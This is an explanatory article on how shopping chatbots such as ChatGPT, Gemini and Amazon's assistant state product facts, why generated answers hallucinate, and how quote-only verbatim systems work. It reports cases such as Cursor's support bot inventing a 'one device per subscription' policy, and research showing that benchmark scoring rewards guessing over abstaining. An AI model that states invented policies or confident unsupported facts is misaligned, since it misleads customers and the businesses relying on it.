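# Chatbots as shopping advisers: generated answers compared with verbatim product facts

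## How a chatbot answers a shopping question

A shopping chatbot is a program that answers, in ordinary language, questions such as what to buy, what a product can do, what it costs and whether the shop will take it back. Some belong to a retailer, as Amazon's does, while others, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general assistants. A conventional search engine returns a list of pages for the shopper to read. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) point out in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, that chatbots go further by selecting products, combining sources and sometimes presenting the result as a personal recommendation.

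Requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, as cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who describe the study as the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use. Although that share is small, OpenAI said in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find, understand and compare products.

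Many of these conversations depend on product facts, which are checkable statements about a product or its sale, such as a specification, price, stock level, return policy or published test verdict. Most chatbots give product facts in generated answers, which a language model composes word by word, with or without sources in its input. The alternative is a quote-only answer, in which every product fact is an exact copy of text or a data field from a source.

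### What a language model does

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts how a text will go on. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until the predictions are good. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

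P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and the loop continues until the answer is complete. After the words "The battery lasts up to", a model might assign "30" a probability of 0.4 and "40" a probability of 0.2, to invent some numbers. Nothing in the loop itself looks a figure up. "Up to 30 hours" and "up to 40 hours" come out of the same procedure and read equally well. Because the choice among likely tokens usually involves some chance, the same question can also get different answers on different occasions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each of their 117 shopping queries three times to every service, and the recommended products often changed between one try and the next. (Changing search results may account for part of that.)

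Google gives users a similar account of AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google says that the technology learns patterns from its training data and uses them to create something new, and that the summaries "can and will make mistakes".

The chatbot a shopper sees also contains a lot of ordinary software. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around the model the harness. It assembles the model's input, calls outside tools such as a web search, and processes what comes back. Much of the difference between kinds of shopping answers depends on what the harness includes in the model's input and whether the model or the harness produces the words on the screen.

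### Four routes to one answer

The manufacturer's data sheet for an invented pair of headphones gives the battery life as "up to 45 hours with noise cancelling off, 30 hours with it on". A shopper asks how long they will last on a flight. The data sheet doesn't mention flights, but most people would switch noise cancelling on in an aircraft cabin, so the useful number is 30 hours, which is longer than any non-stop flight.

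A chatbot can answer from the model's memory, meaning its parameters. The harness passes along the question and the conversation so far, and the model writes a reply such as "You should get around 30 hours, plenty for any flight." That figure is correct, but the model could have given the one for last year's version instead. If the manufacturer launched this pair after the developers collected their training text, the parameters contain nothing about it. The reply includes no source, so a shopper who wants to check it has to find the data sheet themselves.

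Chatbots that can search the web still answer partly from memory. ChatGPT chooses products based partly on responses that the model generates before it considers any new search results, according to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*.

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the harness searches first. It turns the question into one or more queries, fetches documents that look relevant (here the data sheet, a retailer's page and perhaps a review), and puts passages from them in the model's input. The model still writes one token at a time, but its input now includes "30 hours with it on", which should make the right figure much more probable. A good output would be "On a plane you'll want noise cancelling on, which gives you up to 30 hours", with a link to the data sheet.

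This is probably the best answer any of the routes can give this shopper, because it connects the flight to the noise cancelling and gives the number that applies. It is also grounded, meaning that an identified source supports it, though a grounded statement is still false if the source is false. But the model wrote the sentence itself rather than quoting the data sheet, where "up to" appears only before the 45. The model applied it to the 30 as well, which is a sensible reading and very likely what the manufacturer meant, but the data sheet doesn't state it. The model could also have wrongly written "45 hours with noise cancelling on" beside the same link.

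To check a RAG answer, readers have to click through to the sources and read them, and how much they have to read depends on the service. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's interface attached citations to the response as a whole, Gemini linked sources to the particular text they supported, and AI Overviews placed sources inline.

A chatbot can show facts from a product feed without composing any text. A product feed is a structured, regularly updated file or service in which a seller lists products, prices and stock. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* specifies one row per purchasable item and requires nine basic fields in each row, including a title, a description, a price and a stock status. The harness, which is the software around the model, finds the row and displays the contents of a field, such as "79.99 USD" or "in stock", in a fixed layout. The row also holds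 the address of the seller's product page, so the shopper can compare the displayed facts with that page.

This route fails on the flight question. The schema has optional fields for colour, material, weight and dimensions, but none for battery life. A seller can put the data sheet's line in the free-text description, which holds up to about 5,000 characters, but then a program again has to extract the number from prose. A retailer's own database may well have a field for battery life. If that field takes a single number, the seller has to choose between 45 and 30 and leave out the condition that explains the difference.

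Quotation begins as RAG does, with a search for relevant documents. The model then only selects a span, a continuous stretch of text in a source document, and ordinary software copies it to the screen character by character. The shopper reads "up to 45 hours with noise cancelling off, 30 hours with it on", with a link to the data sheet, and can search that page for those exact words. A program can make the same check before the answer appears. The shopper still has to connect "flight" with "noise cancelling on", which should be easy in this case. If no document contains a suitable span, the system should decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

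### Which answers already exist in writing

Lookup and quotation can only deliver an answer that somebody has already written down. Shopping questions vary a good deal in this respect.

| Kind of request | Example for the headphones | Does the answer exist in writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | How long do they run with noise cancelling on? | Yes, in the data sheet |
| Price or stock | What do they cost today? | Yes, in the seller's records, until the next change |
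| Policy | Can I return them once I have opened the box? | Usually, on the seller's returns page, with conditions |
| Reviewer's verdict | Did testers find them comfortable? | Yes, separately in each review |
| Recommendation | Which pair under $300 suits long flights, glasses and a small bag? | No |

A product's specifications rarely change once it is on sale, so a year-old copy is usually still accurate. A chatbot can copy a price exactly and still show the wrong one, because the price may have changed since the last update. OpenAI warns of a delay before a merchant's changes appear in ChatGPT, and advises shoppers to confirm the final price, including taxes and shipping, with the merchant. The product feed does not solve this by itself, because OpenAI's schema does not let sellers schedule a sale in advance. They have to send the new price when the sale begins and again when it ends. *Let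 AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) explains that, for some products, Google will telephone nearby shops on the shopper's behalf to ask about stock, price and promotions.

Return policies come partly as data fields and partly as prose. OpenAI's schema has fields for whether the seller accepts returns, the number of days allowed, and a link to the policy. A chatbot can look up "30 days" in a field, but whether a pair worn on one flight can still be returned depends on the wording of the linked policy. The answer may be in one sentence, or it may require reading two clauses together.

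A chatbot can quote a single tester's verdict or take the average star rating from the feed. But a shopper who asks "What do people think of them?" wants a summary of many reviews. No reviewer has written one, so a person or a model has to compose it. ChatGPT generates its review summaries from reviews on public websites, and OpenAI does not verify those reviews.

A chatbot cannot quote a recommendation that weighs several needs, because no document ranks these headphones by how well they suit this shopper's glasses and luggage. It could quote product facts such as price, weight and battery life, but it has to choose which of them matter and how much. OpenAI's own test of its shopping research feature relies on such facts. OpenAI defines product accuracy as the percentage of products in a response that meet the user's stated requirements, such as price, colour or material, so the test does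 not measure whether the shopper got the best pair.

Sellers can also use the field described in Google's *Question and answer [question_and_answer]* to give a product ready-made questions and answers written by users, merchants or manufacturers. If the headphone maker writes an entry about flights, a system can answer the passenger's question by copying that entry instead of having a model compose an answer. A related field, described in Google's *Document link [document_link]*, takes manuals and other product documents as PDF files, which Google uses mainly in conversational AI to answer detailed questions. A system could equally well use a data sheet supplied this way for RAG or quote from it.

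### The main services in late 2026

The large services combine several routes on one screen, and a shopper often cannot tell from the layout which words came from where.

OpenAI recommends an ordinary ChatGPT response for checking a price or confirming a feature. For harder choices, it launched shopping research in November 2025, a form of RAG that takes a few minutes. It asks clarifying questions, reads product pages and reviews, and writes a buyer's guide with citations. OpenAI trained a small version of GPT-5 for this feature and warned at launch that it might get prices and availability wrong. In March 2026, the company extended a shared technical standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, so that merchants could send their product feeds to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot among the retailers that had joined.

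Feeds have since become more important there. Profound's *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode* reports that retrieval from feeds rose about 6.5-fold after that model's release and overtook web search as a source of product recommendations in shopping mode. Profound has an interest in the subject because it sells tools that help brands appear in AI answers, but Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*, also describes a move towards feeds. In November 2026, Moore (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively*, reported another channel between businesses and ChatGPT's users.

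Even with more feed data, ChatGPT combines copied fields with generated text. The price on a product listing comes from a third-party provider, but the model may have written the shortened title and description next to it. The model also generates labels such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI says this label might mean that reviewers often mention good value, and that it does not guarantee the lowest price. To a shopper, this generated judgement looks like the same sort of information as the copied price.

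Google's shopping answers draw on the Shopping Graph, its catalogue of product listings. The catalogue had passed 60 billion entries by May 2026, according to Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026). AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, breaks a question into subtopics and runs many searches at once, a technique that Google's *Introducing AI Mode in the UK* calls query fan-out. For a shopping question, it returns text with prices, reviews and stock information, or a comparison table. The Gemini app offers similar listings and tables from the same catalogue. In September 2026, Google said that all shopping results in Search, including those in AI Mode, come from the Shopping Graph, according to Search Engine Journal.

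The accuracy of each price in the catalogue depends on how recently Google updated it. According to Srinivasan, the catalogue held 50 billion listings in November 2025, and Google updated 2 billion of them, or one in 25, every hour. That rate does not show how old the other listings were. AI Mode also has a mild form of abstention, since it sometimes shows a set of web links when confidence in the quality or helpfulness of a generated response is too low, according to Google's help page. Since 15 October 2026, shoppers in the United States have also had the Universal Cart, which holds items from several retailers and tracks price drops (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*).

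Amazon's assistant began in 2024 as Rufus and became Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026. An Amazon vice-president told Axios that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025 (*Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). Amazon built Rufus on several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, its own Nova and a custom model. Amazon says the assistant draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, questions and answers from other customers, and the wider web. A retailer that runs its own assistant already has its shop's price and stock records, whereas ChatGPT depends on what merchants and other providers send. Alexa for Shopping also compares products, shows up to a year of price history and can fill a cart or handle routine purchases, according to Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026).

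With those last functions, the service starts to act for the shopper. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, distinguish assistance, where the AI suggests options and the consumer chooses, from delegation, where the AI picks the product and the consumer only approves the purchase. They note that one service can do both, and give Alexa for Shopping as an example of the move towards delegation. OpenAI retreated somewhat from delegation in March 2026, when it let merchants use their own checkouts instead of its Instant Checkout and focused on helping people find products. A shopper who reads "45 hours" under assistance can still open the data sheet before paying, but under delegation the program may already have used that figure to rule out other headphones, and the shopper may see only the pair awaiting approval.

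## Why a generated answer can state a false product fact

A chatbot that writes its own sentences can state "45 hours with noise cancelling on" even though no source contains that claim. Researchers call this a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. Some hallucinations arise from training, either because a fact appeared too rarely in the training data or because the developers' tests favoured answering over abstaining. Others occur even when the model's input includes the correct data sheet.

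### Rare facts

A model answering from memory needs to have seen a product's battery life, because it can't work out the figure the way it can add two numbers it has never seen together. If a pair of headphones is called the HX-4410, for example, nothing in that name implies a battery life of 30 hours. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary and prove a lower bound on how often a calibrated model gets them wrong.

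The proof uses a method, dating back to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone reads a large random sample of product descriptions, and 20% of them are about a product that no other description in the sample mentions. Those products were included by chance, and many equally obscure ones were left out. Turing's estimate is that about 20% of the next descriptions will be about products the reader has not seen before.

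The same reasoning applies to a model in pretraining, the stage in which developers fit it to a huge collection of text. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Because natural text mentions products that are not in the training text about 20% of the time, a calibrated model must assign roughly 20% probability to statements that are not in its training text. Most of those statements will be false, since an unfamiliar pair of headphones has one correct battery life and dozens of plausible wrong ones, and nothing in the training text distinguishes them.

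Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can respond "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that those examples answer exactly once, divided by N. m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

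Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 million training examples, each giving the battery life for one model number in whole hours from 1 to 100. If 20 million of the model numbers occur only once, s is 0.20. Each question has 99 possible wrong answers, so 2/m is about 0.020, and the term with N is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) would be wrong on at least 16.5% of questions drawn from the same mix. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight, so in this example a suitable training method could produce a calibrated model that is wrong on no more than about 20% of such questions.

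Real headphones don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. It assumes that every possible value is equally likely to be correct, but manufacturers often keep last year's battery, so a model that repeats last year's figure will sometimes be right. The bound also needs many possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the headphones fold, m is 1 and 2/m is 2, so the bound gives no information. On the other hand, the theorem assumes error-free training text, and web pages contain mistakes that a model can also learn.

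The theory gives no reason to expect errors about facts that occur many times in the training text, such as the battery life of a best-selling product, which may be on hundreds of web pages. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about academic references, which authors repeat on websites and CVs, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because a model's parameters have to store much besides titles. Models could make errors about popular products for the same reason. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, so a specification that twenty retailers copied from one data sheet may appear there fewer than twenty times.

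Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models to predict each item in a film record (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of facts that occurred only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less well calibrated, which helps to explain why the rate did not rise further. Miao and Kearns then repeated a small part of the training data to make the models overconfident about it. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%, which supports the idea that a model can make fewer errors by being less well calibrated.

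However, giving up calibration does not help a model that keeps making new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data. Such a model will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, if true statements are rare among the possible ones and nothing distinguishes the unseen true ones from the unseen false ones. More training data alone does not remove the problem. The result does not apply to a system that only repeats statements from its data, such as Kalai and colleagues' example of a question-and-answer database that responds "I don't know" to everything else.

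### Rewarded guessing

A language model could avoid many of these errors by abstaining too. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers unintentionally discourage abstention through the benchmarks they use to compare models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter article about the same research, compares this to a multiple-choice test on which a wild guess might be right but a blank always scores zero.

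An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. A guess therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. A model that gives "30 hours" a probability of only 0.4 gets an expected 0.4 points for writing it down.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model so in the question. Let t be the confidence that the tester wants before the model answers, and let the penalty be t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer is then

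p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a slip.) Abstention scores 0 in every column of this table:

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
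| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

How certain an answer needs to be depends on the stakes. A shopper might accept a good guess about battery life but want near certainty about whether a charger suits the local voltage.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit. Benchmark scores can affect models even when they aren't used directly in training, because developers use them to choose between data, methods and finished models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this research published in *Nature* in 2026, includes an experiment on that effect. Four leading models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained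 if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost a point, but it lowered the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

### Random sampling

The software picks each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature adjusts the weights. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "30" has a probability of 0.4 and "40" has 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves "30" twice as likely as "40", and a temperature of 0.5 makes it four times as likely. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

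Some randomness makes a chatbot's answers sound more human, according to an article from Kennesaw State University (2023). On most servers, answers can vary even when the chatbot is restricted to the most probable words, contrary to the article's claim that they would be exactly the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

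The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, now offers repeatable answers based on this work.

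A repeatable answer can still be false. Suppose another pair of headphones lasts 40 hours, but the model gives "30" a probability of 0.4 and "40" a probability of 0.2. About one shopper in five would see the correct figure at temperature 1, while every shopper would see 30 at temperature 0.

Removing the randomness from a chatbot's answers also removes a useful warning, because asking again no longer produces a different answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to a repeated question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A shopper who asks twice and is told that a battery lasts 30 hours, then 40, has good reason to check the data sheet.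 Two matching answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

### How far search and abstention training help

Much of this theory concerns a model that answers from memory straight after pretraining, and a shopping chatbot in 2026 is much more than that. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for such base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but this makes it less calibrated, and the bound then no longer implies that it must hallucinate.

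Search deals with rare facts even more directly. Once the HX-4410's data sheet is in the model's input, how often the battery life appeared in the training text matters much less. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document in its input. A program that can detect a mismatch by comparing the answer with the document can also discard the answer.

There is good evidence that some models have become better at leaving questions unanswered. In the *Nature* paper's run of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly and left 2.6% unanswered. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% incorrectly and left 63.2% unanswered. It also answered slightly fewer correctly, 16.0% against 20.6%. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini always to make its best guess, its error rate rose to 76.7%, so its lower rate without that instruction came mainly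 from leaving more questions unanswered, not from knowledge of more facts.

Larger models still answered too readily when errors were heavily penalized. In February 2026, the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule stated in each prompt. At settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four averaged below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

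The scoring argument also applies to chatbots that can search, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Errors about rare facts should therefore be most common for products with few useful pages, such as an obscure import, a discontinued model or one that went on sale this morning. For a popular product with a good data sheet online, the theory of rare facts probably explains few of the remaining errors.

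### Errors that survive RAG

A model composes its answer even when its input includes a relevant page. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, tested models on facts that Wikipedia's editors had added too recently for the models to have seen in training. Half of the prompts included the passage with the answer, and the other half included an unrelated passage. About 21% of the sentences from Llama-2-7B and about 10% of those from Mistral-7B were hallucinations. Both models ran at temperature 0, so random token selection did not cause the hallucinations. Llama-2-7B's rate was 32% to 40% with one wording of the prompt and about 16% with another. Both models are small and long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current services.

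*Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG* (2025) describes a system that answers shoppers' questions about products and responds "I don't know" when the retrieved text is insufficient. On questions about product variants, its hallucination rate, which counts unsupported and incorrect answers, was 4.38%.

Some errors are already on the page the model draws from. A retailer may still be showing the price from a sale that ended yesterday, or a battery life that the manufacturer has since corrected. If the model repeats the page accurately, comparing the answer with its source will not reveal the error. Testers have found price errors in live services.

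The search may also return a page about a nearly identical product. Alongside the HX-4410, the manufacturer might sell last year's HX-4400 and a cheaper version without noise cancelling, and all three pages might share most of their wording. *RPTune* (2026), which presents a method for searching merchants' catalogues with a language model, analyses such confusions. The researchers ran 700 queries across seven merchants, ten times each. In 8.1% of the runs that ended in an error, the system had found the right product but returned the wrong variant. At one merchant, the share was 27.2%. These are percentages of the errors, so they do not give the overall risk of a mix-up. The wrong variant can mean the wrong size or colour, and a specification taken from its page may also be wrong.

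At other times, the model writes a different figure even when the correct page is in its input. Ridder and Schilling distinguish parametric knowledge, which a model acquires in training, from contextual knowledge, which comes with the prompt. Both affect the probability of the next token. If hundreds of training pages listed 40 hours for the HX-4400, and one retrieved data sheet lists 30 for the HX-4410, the model may still be more likely to write "40" for the HX-4410.

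A generated answer can mislead by leaving out a condition, even if every number in it is correct. "The battery lasts up to 45 hours" omits the data sheet's condition "with noise cancelling off", and a buyer who switches noise cancelling on will get 30 hours. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) classes the omission of crucial details from a supplied document as an intrinsic hallucination, meaning output that conflicts with the model's input. Such an omission is hard to catch automatically, because a program that looks for "45 hours" in the source will find it. Similarly, "You can return them within 30 days" misleads buyers if the return policy covers only unopened boxes.

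When a page does not mention an attribute, the model may infer it from the product's title. A listing for "HX-4410 Wireless Travel Headphones" might not mention a case, but many travel headphones come with one, so a model may well write "includes a carrying case". *Sentry* (2026), a method for helping AI agents recover from failures, includes written rules for shopping agents. Under these rules, the agent should not infer size, colour, material or compatibility from the title alone. If an attribute is missing, the agent should check the visible options or choose a different product instead of claiming that the item meets the requirement.

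*Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026) describes using a language model to create artificial product listings. When the researchers had the model change a drink's flavour from "vanilla from Madagascar" to "chocolate", it also changed the origin to Switzerland, without being told to. The researchers count this as a success because it shows that the model has learned how product attributes go together. In an answer to a shopper, the same inference would be an unsupported claim about where the product comes from. Such inferences are often correct, which makes the false ones harder to notice. Some benchmarks of shopping advice now count the attributes that a model states without having verified them.

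## How quote-only answers work and what they guarantee

If software copies every product fact from a source, a chatbot cannot state a battery life that no source contains. In August 2023, Kennesaw State University published an article recommending this approach to companies rushing to add ChatGPT or similar tools to their websites. In its hotel example, a traditional language model, which classifies text instead of writing it, identifies what the customer is asking. If the question is about cancelling, ordinary software returns the cancellation policy word for word. If the customer wants a room, the software returns availability and rates from the hotel's records. Vaguer questions, such as which hotel features are most popular, get prepared answers, like the scripts call-centre agents read.

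The article argues that customers who ask the same question should get the same answer, which random sampling can prevent. It also argues that changing one word can matter in a legal text. It does not report a test of the proposal. The design works only for questions that the staff have anticipated, and the classifier can still pick the wrong policy. A guest who asks about a refund for leaving a day early might receive the cancellation policy when the answer is in the terms for early departure.

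### Two disputes over policies

Companies have already lost money and customers because of wrong answers about policies. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the policy did not cover requests made after the trip, according to the Air Canada page on bereavement travel that the reply linked to. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

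Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

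The decision doesn't establish that an AI hallucination caused the error, although commentators often treat the case as one, as does a security executive quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the reply in advance and got the policy wrong. If so, a quote-only system that used the same text would have repeated the mistake. A system that quoted the policy page would have shown Moffatt the restriction.

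Cursor, an AI coding assistant, provides a clearer example of invention. In April 2025, users found that switching between devices logged them out. Those who contacted customer support got an email from "Sam", an AI bot, which described the logouts as expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email presented a limit of "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature", but no such policy existed. Goldman reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions, and that co-founder Michael Truell apologized and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. A bot that could only quote Cursor's policies would have had nothing to quote, so it would have had to abstain or pass the question to a person.

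### From documents to a quotation

VerbatimRAG is free software that uses quotations to answer questions, including ones nobody has anticipated. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes an early version, which answered clinicians' questions from patient records. The same multi-step process would work for a shop's data sheets and policies.

The software indexes and retrieves text as ordinary RAG does. It builds the index before anyone asks a question. According to the project's documentation, KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, it converts the documents to text, divides the text into passages called chunks, and stores each chunk with a list of numbers that represents its content. When a shopper asks how long the headphones last with noise cancelling on, the software also represents the question as numbers and retrieves the chunks whose numbers best match the question's.

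A model then selects the spans that answer the question, which it can do without writing anything. A classifier, for example, reads the question and a chunk together and gives each token a probability of belonging to the answer. The software keeps the tokens above a threshold and converts them into positions in the text. In the data sheet's line "up to 45 hours with noise cancelling off, 30 hours with it on", the last five words begin at character 42, counting from zero, and end just before character 61. The software can use those two numbers to copy "30 hours with it on". Wrong numbers would make it copy the wrong part of the data sheet, but never a figure that the data sheet lacks.

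Alternatively, a general language model can type out the spans. VerbatimRAG's standard instructions tell the model to extract exact text and never paraphrase, but it can still miscopy. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical questions, with each claim to be supported by a verbatim quotation. Ignoring small differences in formatting, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the source, but only 69% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% of those from GPT-4.1 mini did.

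The next step is therefore to check that each quotation is an exact substring of its source. A quotation q passes if the source contains some position i at which

source[i : i + length of q] = q

A text search can check whether a quote appears in its source in a fraction of a second and without judgement, so a shop has little reason to give the job to another language model. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes models that checked whether the pages cited in legal texts supported the passages citing them. For about two-thirds of the bad citations that the models accepted, their output described the page as expressly stating or directly supporting the point. GPT-5 wrongly accepted some difficult citations whose passages quoted the authority word for word. In 92% of those cases, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a text search would have caught the error.

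Developers often loosen the check so that a curly quotation mark or an extra space doesn't make a good quotation fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ignored differences in capitals and minor symbols, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Such allowances need care with product facts, because an ellipsis would let "up to 45 hours … with it on" pass even though it gives the wrong battery life. A check that ignored all punctuation could accept "75 volts" for "7.5 volts".

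Even a strict check accepts fragments that reverse the meaning. The words "noise cancelling off, 30 hours" appear in the data sheet in exactly that order. A simple precaution is to let the model select only whole sentences or table rows.

The software then puts the approved spans into a template, such as "From the manufacturer's data sheet:" followed by the quotation and a link. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025), an article by the software's developers, describes three ways of choosing the template. A business can use one fixed template for every answer, or write several and let the software pick the one whose sample questions are most similar to the shopper's. By default, a language model writes a new template for each question, which makes the answer read more naturally but means the model can again invent information.

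An answer can quote its source exactly and still make a false claim about how the quotations are connected. In an example published by Kovács and colleagues, the template began "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", and the software filled it with three exact sentences from the patient's record. The third was about how well the wound was healing, which cannot have been a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that model-written templates may introduce subtle hallucinations. Their system also had to keep answers under 75 words, so a model rewrote the longer ones, which were then no longer purely verbatim. In a strict quote-only answer, people write the templates and nothing rewrites the result.

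If no span qualifies, the software shows a fixed message instead of an answer, ideally with a link to the page most likely to have the answer. The substring check cannot make this decision alone, because irrelevant sentences also pass it. The selector has to detect when a page about the right product doesn't answer the question.

### How often the selection is right

Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *ACL-Verbatim* by applying VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, a public library of research on language technology. A language model wrote questions that passages from the papers could answer, then shortened them into search queries. For each of 20 of these queries, the software retrieved the five best-matching chunks, giving 100 query-chunk pairs. The researchers judged 47 of the chunks relevant and marked 78 spans in them to quote. The other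 53 contained nothing worth quoting, so the correct response was to abstain.

They scored the models by comparing the words each one selected with the marked words. Precision is the share of selected words that are in the marked spans, and recall is the share of marked words that the model selected. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks all 13 words of the headphones' battery line, and a system quotes only "up to 45 hours". Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 4/13, or 31%, so its F1 is 47%. Another system quotes the whole line and 13 more words about charging, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67%. A shopper using the second system has a little more to read, but one using the first could end up with a flat battery because of the missing text.

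The best F1 came from a 150-million-parameter classifier that the researchers trained for this task on about 21,000 examples labelled by a language model. The general models it beat are far larger.

| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Marked spans quoted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5, the best language model | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% | 20.5% |
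| Mistral Small, told to select whole passages | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 48.7% |

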